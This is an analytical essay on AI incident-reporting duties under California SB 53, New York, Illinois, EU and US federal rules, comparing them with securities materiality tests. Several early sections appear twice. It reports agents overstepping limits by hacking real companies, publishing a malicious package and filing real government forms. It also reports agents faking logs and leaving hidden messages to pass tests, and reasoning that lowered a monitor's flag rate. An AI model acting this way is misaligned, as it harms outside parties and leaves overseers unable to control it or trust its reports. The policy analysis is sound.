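# Deciding which AI failures must be reported and when: materiality tests and drug-safety signal detection compared

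## What is an alignment failure, and what does a duty to report it consist of?

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling an authority, an affected party or the public that an AI system has failed in a way that caused harm or could have. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to report some failures. Any such law has to specify which failures must be reported and how soon. Small failures make this difficult. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, may bypass a restriction without doing any damage, which may be a mere curiosity or an early sign of something worse. Warning signs of this kind preceded the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data.

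A minor case from the same year shows the difficulty. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a model under test a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. The practice page failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that either the practice page failed or the model closed it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to a State Department official cited by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The department processed none of them, and its systems were never compromised. Anthropic discovered the filings in late September and told the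 department on 8 October. The next day it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the filings without naming the agency.

The argument against a law requiring that report is that nobody lost anything, and Anthropic rated these behaviours well below the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer. The argument for one is that an agency that receives a half-finished form through a public web page has little means of knowing that a model sent it, so the developer may be the only party able to report. The behaviour also came back after three months, and there were related incidents. Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and others worked around a fee or an access token to reach data. The case for a legal duty is weak if it rests on the 20 incomplete forms alone, but stronger if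 they are counted among several occasions when a model met an obstacle and did something it should not have done.

### Alignment failures and their neighbours

An alignment failure is an AI system pursuing something its developer or user did not intend. In one kind, deception, the system leads people to believe something false about what it is doing or why. Oversight evasion is behaviour that avoids or weakens the monitoring or limits set by the system's developer. The two often occur together, and California's statute combines them in a clause on models that use "deceptive techniques" to subvert a developer's controls. But an agent can evade oversight without deceiving anyone, for example by openly switching off a log, and a model that invents a test result deceives its user even if it leaves every control intact.

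A plain error differs from an alignment failure in that the system pursues the right aim but makes a mistake, such as misreading a date. In misuse, a person supplies the bad aim. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes people using AI for reconnaissance and tool development in cyberattacks, where the model may be doing just what its user wants. US federal guidance of October 2026 draws a similar distinction. Hoefer explains that the guidance does not count an agent's actions as a failure of control if an adversary directed them, for instance through a prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the agent reads).

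The 20 visa forms could count as either an error or an alignment failure. If the model took the live page for another copy of the exercise, it made a mistake. If it recognised a real government site and carried on, then to finish the job it did something its developer had not intended. The forms look the same either way, so the classification depends on the model's reasoning. Anthropic also lists a behaviour that comes closer to oversight evasion, though on a tiny scale, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

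Recklessness is harder to classify, as Anthropic's handling of its own cybersecurity incidents shows. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that the real targets were part of the simulation.

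Anthropic revised that reading in a longer assessment on 9 September, which also added a fourth incident. Its researchers had reread the models' written reasoning, examined their internal activations, and re-run them from chosen points in the transcripts with the evidence altered. They concluded that the behaviour was misaligned in two ways: biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a readiness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

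In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers edited the transcript to make the simulation less believable, the model behaved much the same, and it stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming that a company with the same name as the fictional target must be part of the exercise.

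The assessment found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. On this account, recklessness is an alignment failure because nobody at Anthropic intended an attack on real companies, but it is neither deception nor oversight evasion.

I would not put much weight on the sharpness of that boundary, and some of Anthropic's own results blur it.

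## What is an alignment failure, and what does a duty to report it consist of?

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling an authority, an affected party or the public that an AI system has failed in a way that caused harm or could have. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to report some failures. Such laws must specify which failures to report and how soon. Small failures are the hardest to judge. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) may bypass a restriction without doing damage, which may be unimportant or an early sign of something worse. Warning signs preceded the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data.

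A minor case from the same year shows the difficulty. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a model under test a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, cite a State Department official who said that the model filed one in May and 19 in August, that the department had processed none of them, and that nobody had compromised its systems. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, leaves open whether the practice page failed or the model closed it. Anthropic discovered the filings in late September and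 told the department on 8 October. The next day it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers such cases without naming the agencies.

The argument against legally requiring that report is that nobody lost anything, and Anthropic rated these behaviours as much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer. The argument for requiring it is that an agency that receives a half-finished form through a public web page has little means of knowing that a model sent it, so the developer may be the only party able to report. The behaviour also came back after three months, and there were other incidents. An Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and in other cases Claude worked around a fee or an access token to reach data. The case for a legal duty is weak if it rests on the 20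 incomplete forms alone, but stronger if they are considered together with the other times a model reached systems or data it should not have.

### Alignment failures and their neighbours

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something its developer or user did not intend. One kind is deception, in which the system leads people to believe something false about what it is doing or why. Oversight evasion is behaviour that avoids or weakens the monitoring or limits that the system's developer has set. Deception and evasion often occur together. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clause in California's statute that covers both, on models that use "deceptive techniques" to subvert a developer's controls. Either can also occur without the other. An agent might openly switch off a log, which evades oversight without deceiving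 anyone. A model that invents a test result deceives its user, even if it doesn't interfere with any controls.

A plain error differs from an alignment failure in that the system pursues the right aim but makes a mistake, such as misreading a date. In misuse, a person supplies the bad aim. Anthropic's (2026) September threat intelligence report describes attackers who use AI for reconnaissance and tool development, and in those cases the model may be doing just what its user wants. Hoefer explains that US federal guidance of October 2026 similarly does not treat an agent's actions as a failure of control if an adversary directed them, for instance through a prompt injection (instructions that someone has planted in material the agent reads).

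The 20 visa forms could be the result of either an error or an alignment failure. The model made a mistake if it took the live page for another copy of the exercise, but if it recognised a real government site and carried on, it did something its developer had not intended in order to finish the job. The forms look the same in both cases, so the classification depends on the model's reasoning. Anthropic also lists a behaviour closer to oversight evasion, though on a tiny scale, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

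Recklessness is harder to classify, as Anthropic's handling of its own cybersecurity incidents shows. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed that the real targets were part of the simulation.

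Anthropic revised that reading on 9 September, in a longer assessment that also added a fourth incident. Its researchers had studied the models' written reasoning more thoroughly, examined their internal activations, and re-run the models from chosen points in the transcripts with the evidence altered. They concluded that the behaviour was misaligned because the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified going on, and they were ready to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

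In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when the researchers edited the transcript to make the simulation less believable, it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that a company sharing the fictional target's name must be part of the exercise.

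The assessment found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. On this account, recklessness is an alignment failure because nobody at Anthropic intended an attack on real companies, but it is not deception or oversight evasion.

That boundary is blurry. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation made the activity look permitted. With the written reasoning removed, the rate rose to about 50%. So the reasoning could weaken monitoring whether or not the model intended it to. This case would count as oversight evasion under a definition based only on effects but, on present evidence, not under one that requires intent.

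The change in interpretation between July and September also matters because, under a rule that covered alignment failures but not operational mistakes, a developer acting in good faith would have had nothing to report in July and several incidents to report six weeks later.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

Reporting schemes also sort events by outcome. In the usual policy sense, an incident is an event that caused harm, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a hazard is a situation that could plausibly lead to harm.

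The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm has happened: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to some of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled them for all users. The OECD's monitor classes this as a hazard, not an incident, because the harm was only plausible (*US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns*, 2026). The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, defines an incident more widely, as "an alleged harm or near harm event".

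The visa filings are not an incident under the OECD's definition. The AI Incident Database could count them as a near harm if the false applications might have misled officials or wasted their time. The federal guidance defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight, even if they affect nobody outside the developer. Hoefer thinks the visa case looks a lot like a control incident. That seems right, though a company could dispute whether the agent's actions were "significant".

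Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. The visa case could count as one incident, two or 20. They also point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them.

### The five parts of a duty to report

A duty to report specifies what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who receives it, what it must contain and what happens if someone fails to comply. The White House issued a rough example on 9 October 2026, in response to Anthropic's disclosure. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had created days earlier, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. The statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but cited no statute.

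The trigger is the condition that makes a failure reportable. Here it was "incidents", which was left undefined. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as covering any instance of rogue behaviour, which, read literally, would include the link shorteners. A trigger based on harm is fairly easy to verify, but the report comes too late to prevent that harm. Reports can come earlier if the trigger is a behaviour, such as a model disabling a monitor, but someone must judge what the model was doing, and Anthropic's first judgement of its own incidents did not last.

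A reporting clock consists of a deadline and the moment it starts running. "Immediately" defines neither very well. The false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about the error in early October and complained of a delay of about two months. If the law had allowed 15 days from the event, the deadline would have passed before Anthropic detected the tip, but if it had allowed 15 days from detection, the company would probably have been on time. Starting the clock at detection is fairer to a developer that could not have known about a failure, but it also favours one that seldom looks. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by starting the clock when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the failure, though this would lead to disputes over what counts as careful.

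Who should receive a report depends on its purpose. An affected agency needs to know quickly so it can discard false records or fix a security weakness. A regulator needs reports from many companies to see a pattern. Anthropic told the White House and each agency involved, and gave the public a less detailed account without names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the agencies' systems. The task force wanted "full transparency" towards both the affected parties and the public, which is hard to reconcile with that precaution.

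Under one proposal that Sidhu and colleagues discuss, reports would give the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people or organisations affected and the surrounding context. The voluntary federal guidance adds slower work, such as reconstructing the agents' actions and finding the root cause. Reporting quickly therefore makes it harder to report completely. Anthropic attributed its overconfident July account partly to its wish to disclose quickly. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would fit that experience better than a single deadline for everything.

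The consequence is what happens to a developer that doesn't report. The task force said it would not tolerate delay, but Curi and colleagues noted that it did not make clear what the penalties would be. Reporting is also risky, because a candid report sets out what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer observes that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. If a company risks more by reporting than by staying silent, it has a reason to interpret the trigger narrowly.

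### Missed dangers and useless reports

Any reporting trigger will miss some events that pointed to a real danger and catch some that didn't. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, because dangerous and harmless events overlap in whatever feature the trigger uses. For example, many agents that end up on a live website are merely confused.

Because real dangers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than useful reports. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 odd events, 100 point to real danger. A strict trigger catches 60 of these and misses 40, and it also picks up 1% of the harmless events. That yields 1,059 reports, about 6% of them useful. A looser trigger catches 95 and misses only five, but it picks up 10% of the harmless events. The recipient then has 10,085 reports to read, fewer than 1% of them useful.

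Anthropic ran into both errors when it searched its own records. The scan behind the July disclosure covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access, including the transcript with the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and a second pass, in which Claude reviewed those, found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The four incidents comprised seven test runs, so the first pass flagged more than a million transcripts for each of those runs. A public office could not handle 9.2 million reports without similar help from a model. Sidhu and colleagues expect balancing sensitivity against the burden of alerts to become harder as AI systems grow.

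Better evidence can sometimes reduce missed failures or false alarms without increasing the other, but moving the threshold cannot. Hiding Mythos 5's written reasoning from the monitor may be an example, provided it does not raise the flag rate on harmless runs.

This trade-off has existed in securities law and drug regulation for decades. Under securities law, a company judges a single fact by whether it would matter to a reasonable investor, given everything else that investor knows. Drug regulators also count reports. They gather many that each prove little and look for a harm that is reported more often with one product than with others.

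## Which AI failures does the law require developers to report today?

In the United States, the binding rules on reporting AI failures come from the states, and California's came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Axios, *Inside California's upcoming year in AI*, 2026). New York and Illinois then passed laws with the same definition of a reportable event. The federal government has made demands and published guidance, but Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The European Union has separate rules.

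### California's four critical safety incidents

SB 53 applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. Such a developer must report any "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
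- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

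These definitions leave large gaps. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report it to California under the weights clause unless somebody was hurt. The words "single incident" also work against aggregation, which means judging related events together when each falls below the threshold. Suppose a model stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in separate attacks. The total loss would be $2 billion, but each attack would fall far below the $1 billion threshold.

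These definitions are narrower than the legislature's findings, which describe incident reporting as a way to keep authorities promptly informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Of the four definitions, only the deception clause can require a report before any harm occurs. The other three apply after people have been hurt or property destroyed, by which time the authorities would probably have heard anyway.

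### Deadlines, recipients and contents

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The statute does not settle what counts as discovery. A developer might learn in June that an agent had reached the internet, and conclude only in August, after studying the agent's reasoning, that the agent had deceived it. The 15 days would have run out in June or July if discovery means learning what happened, but would have started only in August if it means recognising that the event fits the definition. Anthropic took about six weeks to reclassify its own break-ins as alignment failures, so the two readings can easily produce start dates more than 15 days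 apart.

The report can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend it later but does not have to. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), published by the research institute LawAI, lists questions about the Hugging Face breach that such a short report is unlikely to answer. These include how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents should have warned it.

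SB 53 has a second reporting channel that may suit small alignment failures better. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must also publish a safety framework that covers internal risks, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Evidence of oversight evasion could therefore reach the state in a summary even if no single episode met the definition of a critical safety incident.

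The developer would decide how much the summary contains, because the duty is only to summarise its assessments and the state has set no minimum standard for them. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that must report only when it assesses a risk has a reason to assess less, or less rigorously.

Developers submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries through a Cal OES portal for the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which the public can also use to report critical safety incidents. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports and may review the public's. The incident reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law, but officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

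From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report that anonymises and combines information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. This report is SB 53's closest equivalent to the pooled databases that drug regulators use, but it will include only incidents that crossed the threshold, so it would not show a pattern among smaller events. A developer with revenue above $500 million that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty does not apply to them.

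### New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena state that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way as California's SB 53, so a failure that falls outside California's definition also falls outside the other two.

New York gives developers less time to report. Under the version of its law that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature in December 2025, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. If the trigger is the same, the shorter deadline does little for early warning, because developers will seldom have to report anything. Because the 72 hours start at the developer's own determination, developers also have a reason to take longer to decide.

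Arnold and Llerena also criticize some of the state laws for restricting officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models. An agency in Illinois might receive the first evidence of a dangerous kind of deception and be unable to pass it to the federal bodies best placed to act on it.

### The deception trigger, element by element

A developer must report an alignment failure that has not yet hurt anyone only if it meets every element of the deception clause. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. Arnold and Llerena considered soon afterward, that same month, whether the incident met the clause. They thought some elements were arguably present but doubted that all of them were.

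**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which could count as deceiving OpenAI. They may instead have been using every available means to solve the task. In July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and Arnold and Llerena warned that deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions.

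Later evidence makes this element easier to satisfy. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings in late August that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log is a much clearer case of deception than finding an unexpected way out of a sandbox.

**Subverting controls or monitoring.** The clause covers deception only if it serves to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena mention an earlier METR finding in which a model, told to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. The clause probably wouldn't cover this, because the model plainly deceived people about its work but didn't interfere with monitoring. It also wouldn't cover an agent that openly disabled a monitor, because that involves no deception. In the Hugging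 Face case, the agents got around OpenAI's block on internet access. If the false log entries hid this from OpenAI, they would connect the deception to the monitoring.

**The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** Developers run tests that try to provoke deception, and having to report every time one succeeded would discourage testing. SB 53 exempts only these tests, so the exception is narrower than Mission Local's paraphrase, which describes the law as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the test was not designed to produce an attack on a real company, so they considered this requirement arguably met.

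Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Autonomous hacking can make an agent's actions more serious, but so can most improvements in AI capability.

I think the case for meeting this element is stronger than they allow. Two of the three routes to catastrophe in SB 53 are an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. But the statute gives no baseline for "increased", so a developer could argue that the breach demonstrated no increase because it was testing the model's hacking ability and already knew the model was capable. Under that argument, a developer would have less to report if it already believed its model was more dangerous.

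Anthropic's cases from the same summer fail earlier elements of the test. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, so the deception element is not met. The 20 visa applications also involved no known deception of Anthropic.

Arnold and Llerena also object to the structure of the clause. Often only an investigation can establish whether an agent was deceptive and whether the episode indicates greater risk to the public. A report is supposed to supply the facts for that investigation, but under SB 53 the developer doesn't have to report until it has established both.

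### The state's finding on the Hugging Face breach

California officials reached the same practical result. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

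That is a fair reason for a threshold, because AI companies suffer phishing attacks and leaked passwords like other companies, and an emergency office doesn't need a report of each one. But it is a weak reason to exclude this breach, in which the developer's own models were the attackers. A rule could exclude ordinary cybersecurity incidents and still cover attacks that a model carries out without instructions.

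Snow also spoke before METR's findings about the falsified logs came out. Those findings bear directly on the deception element, so his answer is better evidence of how the state interprets its threshold than of how the clause applies to the facts now known.

Others at the hearing doubted whether the law was working. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She also said it was well known that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders also opposed it, but since the breach they have called for a stronger SB 53.

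### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death counts, and unlawful discrimination counts in principle even if nobody is physically injured, but a near miss does not.

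Two separate duties use this concept. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. The provider must notify the authorities of the country where the incident occurred as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

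Article 73's reporting duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect until the Act's requirements for those systems apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported that month.

Article 55 matters more to the companies discussed here. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and requires their providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't define that phrase in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines in days. Companies can use this voluntary code to show compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

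The Code repeats the limits of two, 10 and 15 days and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies out its own weights. That category fits the Hugging Face breach better than anything in SB 53. Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The Code also provides for data on near misses, but only where they seem connected to a serious incident the company is already reporting.

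It is less clear whether these duties apply to a model that the developer has never sold or released. The Act excludes research, testing and development on models before they go on the market, which suggests there is no duty, and at least one of the two models in the breach was unreleased. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the Code's commitment on incidents covers that whole life. An incident during the testing of a model that later goes on sale might therefore count. The rules probably don't cover a model that the developer only ever uses internally, however capable it is.

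OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, but a cautious company might do so without being certain that the law required it. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, after the breach.

The European reports could become a useful source for American officials. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements. The US government might then learn of an American company's failure from the EU before it hears from California's government.

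### Federal demands and voluntary practices

As written, the White House task force's demand of 9 October 2026 for immediate disclosure went much further than any of these laws. The process was "not optional", according to the statement that Curi and colleagues published. But the demand rests on a nonbinding understanding with developers, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*.

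The following week, at its first formal meeting on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents, Hoefer writes. It also adopted a charter and began a 120-day period of work that runs into February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability".

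The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA then published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for developers that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance defines control incidents to include breaches of "explicit or implicit" policies and controls, so a behaviour can count even if the developer had not foreseen and forbidden that exact behaviour.

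This trigger suits small alignment failures better than the other American ones. It does not require injury, deception or catastrophic risk, and it is written for the period before release, when the Hugging Face breach occurred. The breach would easily meet it, but developers can ignore the trigger without breaking the law.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way to comply, provided that its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose this option would violate SB 53 if it failed to meet the federal standards. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable, but only against developers that opted in, and few would opt in to a broader reporting duty than they already have.

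By November the administration was trying incentives. Eastland reports that at a meeting on 12 November, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes the meeting as partly about getting banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. These reports would come from victims, who may not know which model was involved or why the attack happened.

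More lenient treatment by federal agencies would remove one reason for companies to stay silent about failures, but they could still face private lawsuits and action by state officials such as California's attorney general, who has announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach.

The most recent federal step does not address incident reporting. In early December, the six companies in the White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) accepted deadlines for five commitments, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee review. The new teams and auditors may well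 find more alignment failures, but none of the commitments requires a company to tell the government about them.

The table compares the rules and demands as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Is harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Yes, except under the deception clause |
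| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | State of New York | Same as California |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | Yes, including breaches of fundamental rights |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, though under the Code a serious cybersecurity breach is enough |
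| White House statement, October 2026 (no statute cited) | "Incidents", undefined | "Immediately" | Government, affected parties and the public | No |
| Federal key practices, October 2026 (voluntary) | Control incident | No legal deadline | Affected parties, government and the public | No |

Most reporting triggers that don't require harm are in the documents with the least legal force. SB 53's deception clause is the exception, but its other conditions excluded the Hugging Face breach.

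### Proposals to widen the duty

California may be the first to change this. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom's office released recommendations to "expand safety incident reporting" (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement does not specify a new trigger or deadline. It is more specific about the other proposals, which include independent testing throughout a model's development, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors.

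These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published the same month, also concludes that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

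Three AI bills are before Congress or in draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would oversee the evaluation of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a wider reporting duty in California could remain in force if any of them passed. Even the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the strongest of the three, would delay most of its measures until 18 months after it passed.

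A wider reporting duty in California would almost certainly need a new statute. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the annual review it requires from the state's Department of Technology is narrow. The department must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which affect who must report. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

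## How does securities law decide that a fact must be disclosed?

US securities law requires companies with publicly traded shares to tell investors certain facts. The reasonable-investor test for materiality largely determines which ones. The Supreme Court defined the test in 1976 and extended it to uncertain events in 1988. Accountants also have to apply it to small errors in company accounts. Since December 2023, companies have had to apply it to cyberattacks too, and they must report an attack within days of deciding it is material.

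### The reasonable investor and the total mix

The definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and put five nominees on TSC's board of ten. The board then proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National for National's securities, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about National's influence and the value of the offer.

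The appeals court had defined material facts as all those that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this standard was too low. Managers afraid of being sued over minor omissions would disclose everything and "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Under the Court's own test, materiality requires a "substantial likelihood" that the missing fact would have seemed important to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. In other words, disclosing the fact would probably have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available".

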